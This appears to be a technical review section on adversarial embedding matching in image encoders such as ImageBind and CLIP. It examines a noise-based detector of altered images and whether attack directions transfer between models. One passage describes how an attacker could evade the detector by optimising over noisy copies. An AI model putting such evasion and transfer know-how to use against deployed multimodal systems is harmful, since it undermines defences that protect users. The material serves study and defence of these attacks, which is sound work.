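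The detector's 64% accuracy at a noise level of 0.03 doesn't fit well with the earlier noise test. If it classified all the unmodified images correctly, it detected only 28% of the modified ones. But if most matched images revert at that noise level, it should have detected more than half. The noise level needed to make an image revert probably varies a lot between images, and the earlier test may have used ones that revert easily.

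The wide range from 0.04 to 0.3 is still impressive, and the method needs no access to the encoder's weights. Salman and colleagues also propose it for images matched to texts. However, where classes are more similar than Imagenette's, more unaltered photographs will be close to a boundary, and noise will change their labels too. Salman and colleagues accept that the right noise level may differ between datasets, so an analyst should set it using unaltered images from the intended application. The analyst should also report the false-alarm rate separately, since most images a working system receives will be unaltered.

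The detector is also less likely to catch larger changes. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) tested images altered by up to 8 levels to mislead BLIP-2, a vision-language model. The attack lowered a CLIP-based score of the model's output from 30.4 to 20.3. Adding noise of 8 levels, or about 0.03, raised the score only to 22.7, so more than three-quarters of the drop remained. ImageBind's matched images typically differ from the originals by only about one level, which may be why noise undoes them so easily.

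An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it by adding random noise to several copies of the image at each step of gradient descent and minimising the average distance between their embeddings and the target embedding. If the descent succeeds, the image keeps its new class under noise, and the detector classifies it as unmodified. Salman and colleagues tested only images made without this precaution, so their 100% accuracy doesn't apply to such an attacker.

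## Testing whether a local description holds for another model

Salman and colleagues say that their method and results don't depend on a model's details, and they expect similar results for other transformers. Their experiments show that the procedure runs on other models, but give much weaker evidence that those models have the same kind of local structure. They don't test transfer, that is, whether an input change found on one model has the same effect on another.

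These claims are separate, so evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, the toy encoder f(x1, x2, x3) = (3·x1, 0.5·x2 + x3²) and a second encoder, (3·x3, 0.5·x2), have the same spectrum at the origin, with gains of 3 and 0.5 and one null direction. Comparing only the gains would not reveal that x1 is the most sensitive direction of the toy encoder but the null direction of the second.

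### What the checks on other architectures cover

The procedure needs an input that can vary continuously and informative derivatives. Salman and colleagues state the first condition and add that the Jacobian can be estimated accurately. But an accurate derivative can still be useless. It is zero almost everywhere in an encoder that rounds its internal values, and in one adversarially trained classifier it pointed in the wrong direction.

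Besides ImageBind, Salman and colleagues matched embeddings on three sizes of CLIP and on five other vision transformers (BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN). These models differ quite a lot. For example, Swin computes attention within shifting windows, while ViTMAE and ViTMSN learn from partly masked images. Embedding matching also works on convolutional encoders, so there is little doubt that the procedure works on encoders other than ImageBind.

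The evidence about structure is weaker because each of these checks uses only a few example images, and the CLIPSeg check uses just one. Three successes in three attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Salman and colleagues plot singular values only for ImageBind, so their other examples don't show whether a few directions dominate in Swin or BEiT.

Some of the structure can be worked out without an experiment. The two smaller CLIP models have 512 embedding numbers, so each must have a null space of at least 150,016 dimensions for a 224 by 224 image. Experiments are needed to find how steeply the gains fall and how close the nearest image in another class is. Both depend on training. Chung and Kim found quite different effective ranks across 26 encoders, and robust training made matching much harder without changing the architecture.

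Salman and colleagues ran gradient descent separately on each model. Their Swin examples show that someone who has Swin's weights can match Swin's embeddings, but they don't show whether an image matched on ImageBind would also match on Swin. Testing that takes only one evaluation of Swin per image.

### Comparing the input directions of two encoders

A direction can have the same effect on encoders A and B only if their Jacobians agree along it. The Jacobians are comparable only if both encoders take the same input, so the analyst should fix one cropped image x with colour values between 0 and 1 and include each encoder's own normalisation in its function f. If B expects 384 by 384 pixels, its function should also include the resizing from 224 by 224, so that both Jacobians have 150,528 columns.

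Let the columns of V_A and V_B be the k input directions with the largest gains for models A and B. The singular values of V_A^T V_B are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one left among directions perpendicular to those already paired. The average squared cosine measures how much the subspaces overlap, and the same measure tracks how J turns along a path.

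A random unit vector in m dimensions has on average k/m of its squared length in a fixed k-dimensional subspace, so unrelated k-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of k/m. For k = 50 and m = 150,528, the expected overlap is 0.00033, and even the smallest principal angle would be about 88 degrees.

Overlap can easily exceed this chance level without meaning much. Suppose two encoders responded only to detail that survives at 32 by 32 pixels, and were otherwise unrelated. Their subspaces would lie in the same 3,072 dimensions, so the expected overlap would be 50/3,072 = 0.016, or 49 times the nominal chance level. An overlap of 0.05 would be 150 times the nominal level, but on average 95% of the squared length of A's leading directions would still lie outside B's leading subspace.

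The overlap also depends on the cutoff. A's directions might coincide with B's 51st to 100th directions, whose gains could be almost as large as the 50th. It helps to compute B's response to A's directions as well:

```
J_a, J_b = jacobian(f_a, x), jacobian(f_b, x)
s_a, V_a = leading_directions(J_a, k)    # V_a is m by k
s_b, V_b = leading_directions(J_b, k)
cosines  = torch.linalg.svdvals(V_a.T @ V_b)
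overlap  = cosines.square().mean()
response = (J_b @ V_a).square().sum() / s_b.square().sum()
```

The last line divides B's total squared response to A's directions by the largest total that any k perpendicular directions can produce. A value of 1 means that A's directions produce as large a total squared response in B as B's own directions do.

These numbers describe infinitesimal steps, so the analyst should finish by measuring how far B's embedding moves over finite steps. For each of A's directions v, the analyst computes f_B(x + tv) at several distances t and compares the movement with that from equal steps along B's own leading directions. As a control, the analyst can repeat the test after scrambling the phases of v's Fourier transform, which keeps its balance of coarse and fine detail but destroys the pattern. If the scrambled versions move B's embedding just as far, B isn't responding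 to the specific patterns in A's directions.

The comparison should also include untrained copies of both networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same items in the same pattern. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so the architecture alone can produce a high score. The paper measured activations in language models, but the architecture could also explain an overlap between two vision transformers.

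### Why embedding directions need a rotation first

The input directions of two encoders share the same pixels, but their embedding directions have no shared coordinates. Number 17 in one embedding has no particular relation to number 17 in another, and the embeddings may not even be the same length. Suppose encoder B is encoder A followed by a rotation Q. Then J_B = Q·J_A, and

J_B^T J_B = J_A^T Q^T Q J_A = J_A^T J_A.

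The gains and input directions therefore stay the same, while each embedding direction u becomes Qu. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) uses this property to compare networks through their pullback metrics without aligning their coordinates.

To compare the u's, the analyst first has to estimate the rotation from matched data, such as both models' embeddings of the same few thousand images. The rows of X_A and X_B are those embeddings, with each model's average subtracted. If the singular value decomposition of X_B^T X_A is UΣV^T, the best rotation is R = UV^T. This is the orthogonal Procrustes method, which also allows reflections. When the embeddings have different dimensions, R matches the smaller space to only a subspace of the larger one.

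Testing R requires images that were not used to fit it. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free parameters, so it can fit a small set of images very well by chance. Fitting R to the u's themselves would be worse. A rotation can carry any k perpendicular unit vectors exactly onto any other k, so the agreement would be perfect for any two encoders.

A good fit on photographs doesn't show that the Jacobians agree. If f_B(x) = R·f_A(x) held for every input near x, differentiating would give J_B = R·J_A. But the fit covers only the photographs in the collection, and almost every small change to one of them produces an image outside it. FARE encoders, for example, agree closely with the original encoder on unaltered images but respond much less to pixel changes.

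The two encoders may also differ by a general linear map M, which stretches some embedding directions more than others. Then J_B = M·J_A, and if M is invertible, the null spaces are identical but the leading directions can differ considerably. Comparing the complete normal spaces would reveal the shared null space. For two encoders with 1,023 non-zero gains each, a high overlap at k = 1,023 and a low one at k = 50 would suggest that they respond to the same set of changes but differ in which ones they respond to most strongly. The chance level at k = 1,023 is 0.0068.

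### Comparing sensitivity over a whole dataset

In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) average the pullback metric over a dataset, because a single image may not be typical. They restrict the metric to K chosen input directions, which makes it a small K by K matrix, and add a little to its diagonal so that it can be inverted. Their distances, like those of Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, require every direction to have a positive length, but the full J^T J of an image encoder has a huge null space, so some restriction of this kind is necessary.

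If G_A and G_B are the two averaged matrices, let λ_i be the eigenvalues of G_A^(-1/2)·G_B·G_A^(-1/2). Each λ is a ratio of squared responses along some direction. The distance between the encoders is

d = √(Σ (ln λ_i)²).

No |ln λ_i| can exceed d, so for any mixture of the chosen changes, B's average squared response is between e^(−d) and e^d times A's. The published similarity score is exp(−d/√K), and dividing by √K makes the two models look more alike than this bound guarantees. With K = 32 and a score of 0.9, d is 0.60, so B's average squared response could be from 55% to 181% of A's.

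Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested whether the score could be used to match each of the eight layers of a small convolutional network to its counterpart in independently trained copies. The matches were correct 85.1% of the time with 768 random input directions and 93.8% with the main directions in which the images vary, compared with 12.5% for guessing. CKA on ordinary activations did slightly better, at 94.4%. The result shows that sensitivities are partly reproducible across training runs of the same architecture.

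Their test with image deformations is closer to a test of transfer. For each class, they searched for deformations to which one group of networks was more sensitive than another, then tried them on images and networks not used in the search. The groups were ResNet-18 networks and small vision transformers. The deformations separated the groups with an average score of 1.10, compared with 0.43 for deformations from random contrasts and 0.03 when the researchers shuffled the group labels. The deformations from the search scored higher than the controls in all ten splits of the networks.

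So a direction can have a predictable effect on unseen networks of the same type, and a different effect on other types. The same method separated ordinary ResNet-18 networks from adversarially trained ones, but it hardly distinguished between two of the adversarial training methods. This suggests that the effect depends on training as well as architecture. All of these networks are small and trained on CIFAR-10, so the results may not carry over to encoders like ImageBind.

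### How far a class-changing direction transfers

A direction can change the class on two models even if their Jacobians agree poorly. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of model A's and model B's class margins at x, and let c be the cosine between them. To first order, a step along −g_A lowers B's margin c times as much as an equal step along −g_B. If c is positive, moving along −g_A therefore reaches B's boundary at about 1/c times the shortest distance.

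Suppose the cosine c between the two gradients is 0.2, which puts them 78 degrees apart, and B's nearest boundary is at a distance of 0.5. A step along A's gradient then has to be 2.5 long, or 5 times that distance, to reach the boundary. On an ImageBind-sized picture, this is only about 1.6 levels per pixel. If the gradients were unrelated, the step would typically have to be 388 times the distance. Successful transfer of an attack is therefore evidence that c is well above chance, but it doesn't show that the two encoders respond in the same way.

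The 2017 measurements by Tramèr and colleagues fit this picture. They took the perpendicular class-changing directions that they had found on one MNIST classifier and tried them on another:

| Networks | Directions that worked on the source | Directions that also worked on the target | Transfer rate of a single gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 (56%) | 94% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 (15%) | 69% |

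The single gradient step transferred far more often than the typical perpendicular direction did. If a step along the source's gradient has a fraction c of the target's full first-order effect, each of k mutually perpendicular directions has c/√k on average, because it contains only 1/√k of that gradient. For k = 15 and c = 0.5, that is 13%, compared with 50% for the gradient itself.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' boundaries. Along a direction chosen to fool the source, the source's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. When the target was adversarially trained, that gap grew to 0.63. The transfer test allowed changes of length up to 5, enough to overshoot both boundaries, which explains much of the transfer. Changes that stop exactly at A's boundary should transfer much less often.

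### A sufficient condition and a counterexample

Tramèr and colleagues proved that one kind of change to inputs transfers between models under certain conditions. The change is computed without a model and moves every input of one class straight towards the average of the other class in pixel space.

Their theorem covers classifiers of the form w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into features. Let δ be half the difference between the two classes' average features, and let Δ be the cosine between w and δ. The theorem requires Δ to be much larger than the classifier's error rate. It also requires φ to turn the pixel change into a feature change that points mostly towards the other class. If the feature change is a·δ towards the other class plus a sideways part b⊥ times as long as δ, the averages must satisfy

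E[a] ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ)·E[|b⊥|].

With Δ = 0.5, each unit of sideways movement requires one extra unit of movement towards the other class to offset it. Any two classifiers that meet these conditions will both misclassify some shifted inputs of the same kind, although the theorem guarantees only a nonzero probability of error.

On the task of telling 3s from 7s, with changes of length 4, the accuracies were:

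| Classifier | Original digits | Shifted digits | Features meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | no |

The convolutional network still made errors on 24% of the shifted digits, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is less likely to help with photographs, where the average picture of a class is mostly a blur.

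The counterexample shows that two accurate, easily fooled models needn't share any weakness. Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels at the centre of each digit so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels then identifies the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic classifier can use it, not the linear one. Changing the sign of the product fools the quadratic classifier and leaves the linear one unaffected, while the usual gradient attack on the linear classifier doesn't fool the quadratic one. Before the pixels were altered, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two classifiers.

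Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a clean shortcut, but high accuracy and high sensitivity in both models still aren't enough to predict transfer.

### Jacobians of large language and vision models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) is the largest comparison of Jacobians so far, covering 45 language, vision and multimodal models. The hypothesis is that large models converge on a shared representation of the world even when they learn from different kinds of data.

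They average their Jacobian from a hidden layer to the final layer over many inputs. For each word or image class with output weights u, they compute v = J^T u, the change at the hidden layer that raises its score fastest. v has the same form as the margin gradient J^T w, but it is a direction in hidden-layer space rather than a change to pixels.

The researchers found that language models from different families arrange these vectors in similar patterns. The average CKA rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 near the end. It was 0.64 using the output weights alone, and 0.57 when they kept the trained output weights but randomised the blocks. Training the blocks therefore adds a moderate amount of agreement.

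Murphy and Brostow fitted a Procrustes rotation between two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from the first model to the second. Adding a mapped vector to the second model's hidden state changed the scores of about 2,500 other words in roughly the same pattern as adding the second model's own vector, with rank correlations of 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 near the end. The rotation did about 92% as well as the best linear map, so most of what a linear map can transfer needs no stretching.

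Transfer between language models and image classifiers was much weaker. The 19 vision transformers in this test had learned to classify ImageNet pictures without seeing any text. All 437 pairs of a vision model and a language model transferred in both directions, but a language model's vector had 23% of the effect of the vision model's own vector, and a vision model's vector had 20% of the effect of the language model's own. About two-thirds of the effect also raised the scores of closely related classes.

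Vectors transferred better between video classifiers. After a rotation fitted on other actions, a vector from one architecture made another architecture predict the intended action for 48% to 68% of clips. With rotations fitted to shuffled pairs of actions, the figure was at most 0.2%.

The exceptions matter most for pretrained encoders. Murphy and Brostow found no such agreement for DINOv2 and DINOv3 with linear classifiers on top. These encoders shared fewer nearest neighbours with the language models than versions with randomised blocks did (0.140 compared with 0.174), and agreement was lower for larger encoders. For the image encoders of CLIP and the similar SigLIP 2, agreement disappeared once the researchers removed what the corresponding text encoders could explain. They conclude that this agreement seems to require training through to a meaningful output, such as words or classes.

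Even where the rotation works, the results are mainly evidence about how the later parts of two networks use their representations. They don't show that the same pixel changes affect both encoders alike, because a change to a hidden layer may not correspond to any small change in the image, and the layers below it can have quite different Jacobians in the two encoders.

### Relative geodesic representations

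Another way to connect two encoders, without fitting a rotation, is to describe each embedding by its distances to a fixed set of anchor images. If the two encoders' embeddings differ only by a rotation, these distances are identical. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) measures the distances with a pullback metric. The metric uses the Jacobian of a decoder D on top of the embedding, so two embeddings are far apart if D's output changes a lot along the path between them.

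The shortest such path is hard to compute for a large model. Yu and colleagues follow the straight line between the embeddings instead, divide it into N short steps with endpoints z_0, …, z_N, and add up the output changes:

length ≈ Σ ‖D(z_j) − D(z_{j−1})‖.

On small image autoencoders, 8 steps were enough to rank distances almost exactly as the true shortest paths did.

They then compared a ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2, using 500 or 1,000 anchors. The task was to take an image's description from one encoder and find the same image among the descriptions from another. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct image, so a perfect score is 1.

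| Dataset | Cosine similarity to anchors | Metric from a classifier | Metric from an image-identity head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The image-identity head learns to tell individual training images apart, and its distance is the angle between two outputs. This distance did best on all five datasets. The metric from an ordinary classifier did worse than cosine similarity on three of them, probably because a classifier discards the differences between images of the same class. It did better than cosine similarity on a task that needs only the class. When Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on one encoder's descriptions and used it with another's, the average accuracy on SVHN was 59% with the ordinary classifier's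 metric and 38% with cosine similarity.

These results show that different encoders arrange ordinary images in related ways, particularly after extra training on a shared dataset. They provide little evidence about whether small input changes transfer between encoders, because the researchers never altered an image. The results also depend heavily on the choice of distance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise warns, more generally, that apparent convergence between models depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

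### Inputs that are equivalent for only one network

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from model metamers, which are artificial inputs that gradient descent has adjusted until their activations at one layer match those of a natural input. The procedure is a form of embedding matching, but the match is used to test whether other models or people also treat the two inputs as the same.

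In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to compare artificial networks with human perception. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they tested more than a dozen vision architectures and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 object categories. People could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. Two models of hearing gave similar results with spoken words.

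Other networks fail to recognise the metamers too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports this finding from the earlier work and attributes it to quirks that each network gets from its architecture and training data. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* found that recognition of late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 also fell sharply for every other network it used as an observer. Metamers from adversarially trained networks are easier to recognise, although Feather and colleagues found that no training method closed the gap with people.

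This seems to conflict with a dimension count. The null spaces of two encoders with ImageBind's dimensions must share at least 148,480 dimensions, which is more than 99% of either one. A short random step in A's null space therefore also lies almost entirely in B's null space.

Metamers fail because, unlike short random steps, they can be very far from the natural image. Over such a distance, even the small part of the change that lies in B's normal space can move B's embedding a long way, and curvature adds to the movement. An analyst who wants to show that A's null directions transfer should therefore compare steps along them with random steps of the same length, since most random steps also have little effect on B's embedding. The claim is interesting only if the steps along A's null directions move B's embedding clearly less than the random steps do.

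Transfer also depends on which equivalent inputs the search finds. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* compared metamers with images from its own gradient-free search, which keeps only one unit's activation nearly fixed. For late layers of the ordinary ResNet-50, other networks recognised the search images far more often than the metamers, even though the search images were further from the reference. The metamer results therefore apply to the inputs that gradient descent tends to reach, and other members of the same equivalence class may transfer better.

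### Conditions for carrying a description over

| What carries over | Condition | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure | Continuous input and informative derivatives | Strong: it works on many transformers and on convolutional encoders |
| A large null space | Far fewer embedding numbers than input numbers | Certain, by counting dimensions |
| A few dominant gains, or close images in other classes | Similar training as well as similar architecture | Moderate: Salman and colleagues show only a few images for most models |
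| Leading input directions | Equal preprocessing, a subspace overlap well above that of untrained copies, and a measured response in the second model | Limited: Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani found partial agreement in small CIFAR-10 networks |
| A class-changing step | A step long enough to cross both boundaries | Good for small MNIST classifiers, from Tramèr and colleagues |
| A shift towards another class's average | Output weights and features aligned with the difference between the class averages | Proved by Tramèr and colleagues, but only for a non-zero chance of error |
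| Hidden-layer directions for words or classes | A rotation fitted on other words or classes, and training through to a meaningful output | Good between language models and between video models, weak between language and image models, absent for DINO encoders, according to Murphy and Brostow |
| The arrangement of ordinary images | Shared anchors and a distance suited to the task | Mixed: Yu and colleagues got very different results from different distances |
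| Null directions, over short steps | A smaller response in the second model than to random steps of the same length | Small responses are expected from the dimension count alone |
| Distant inputs with equal embeddings | Direct measurement on the second model | Mostly negative for late layers of ordinary networks, better for robust ones |
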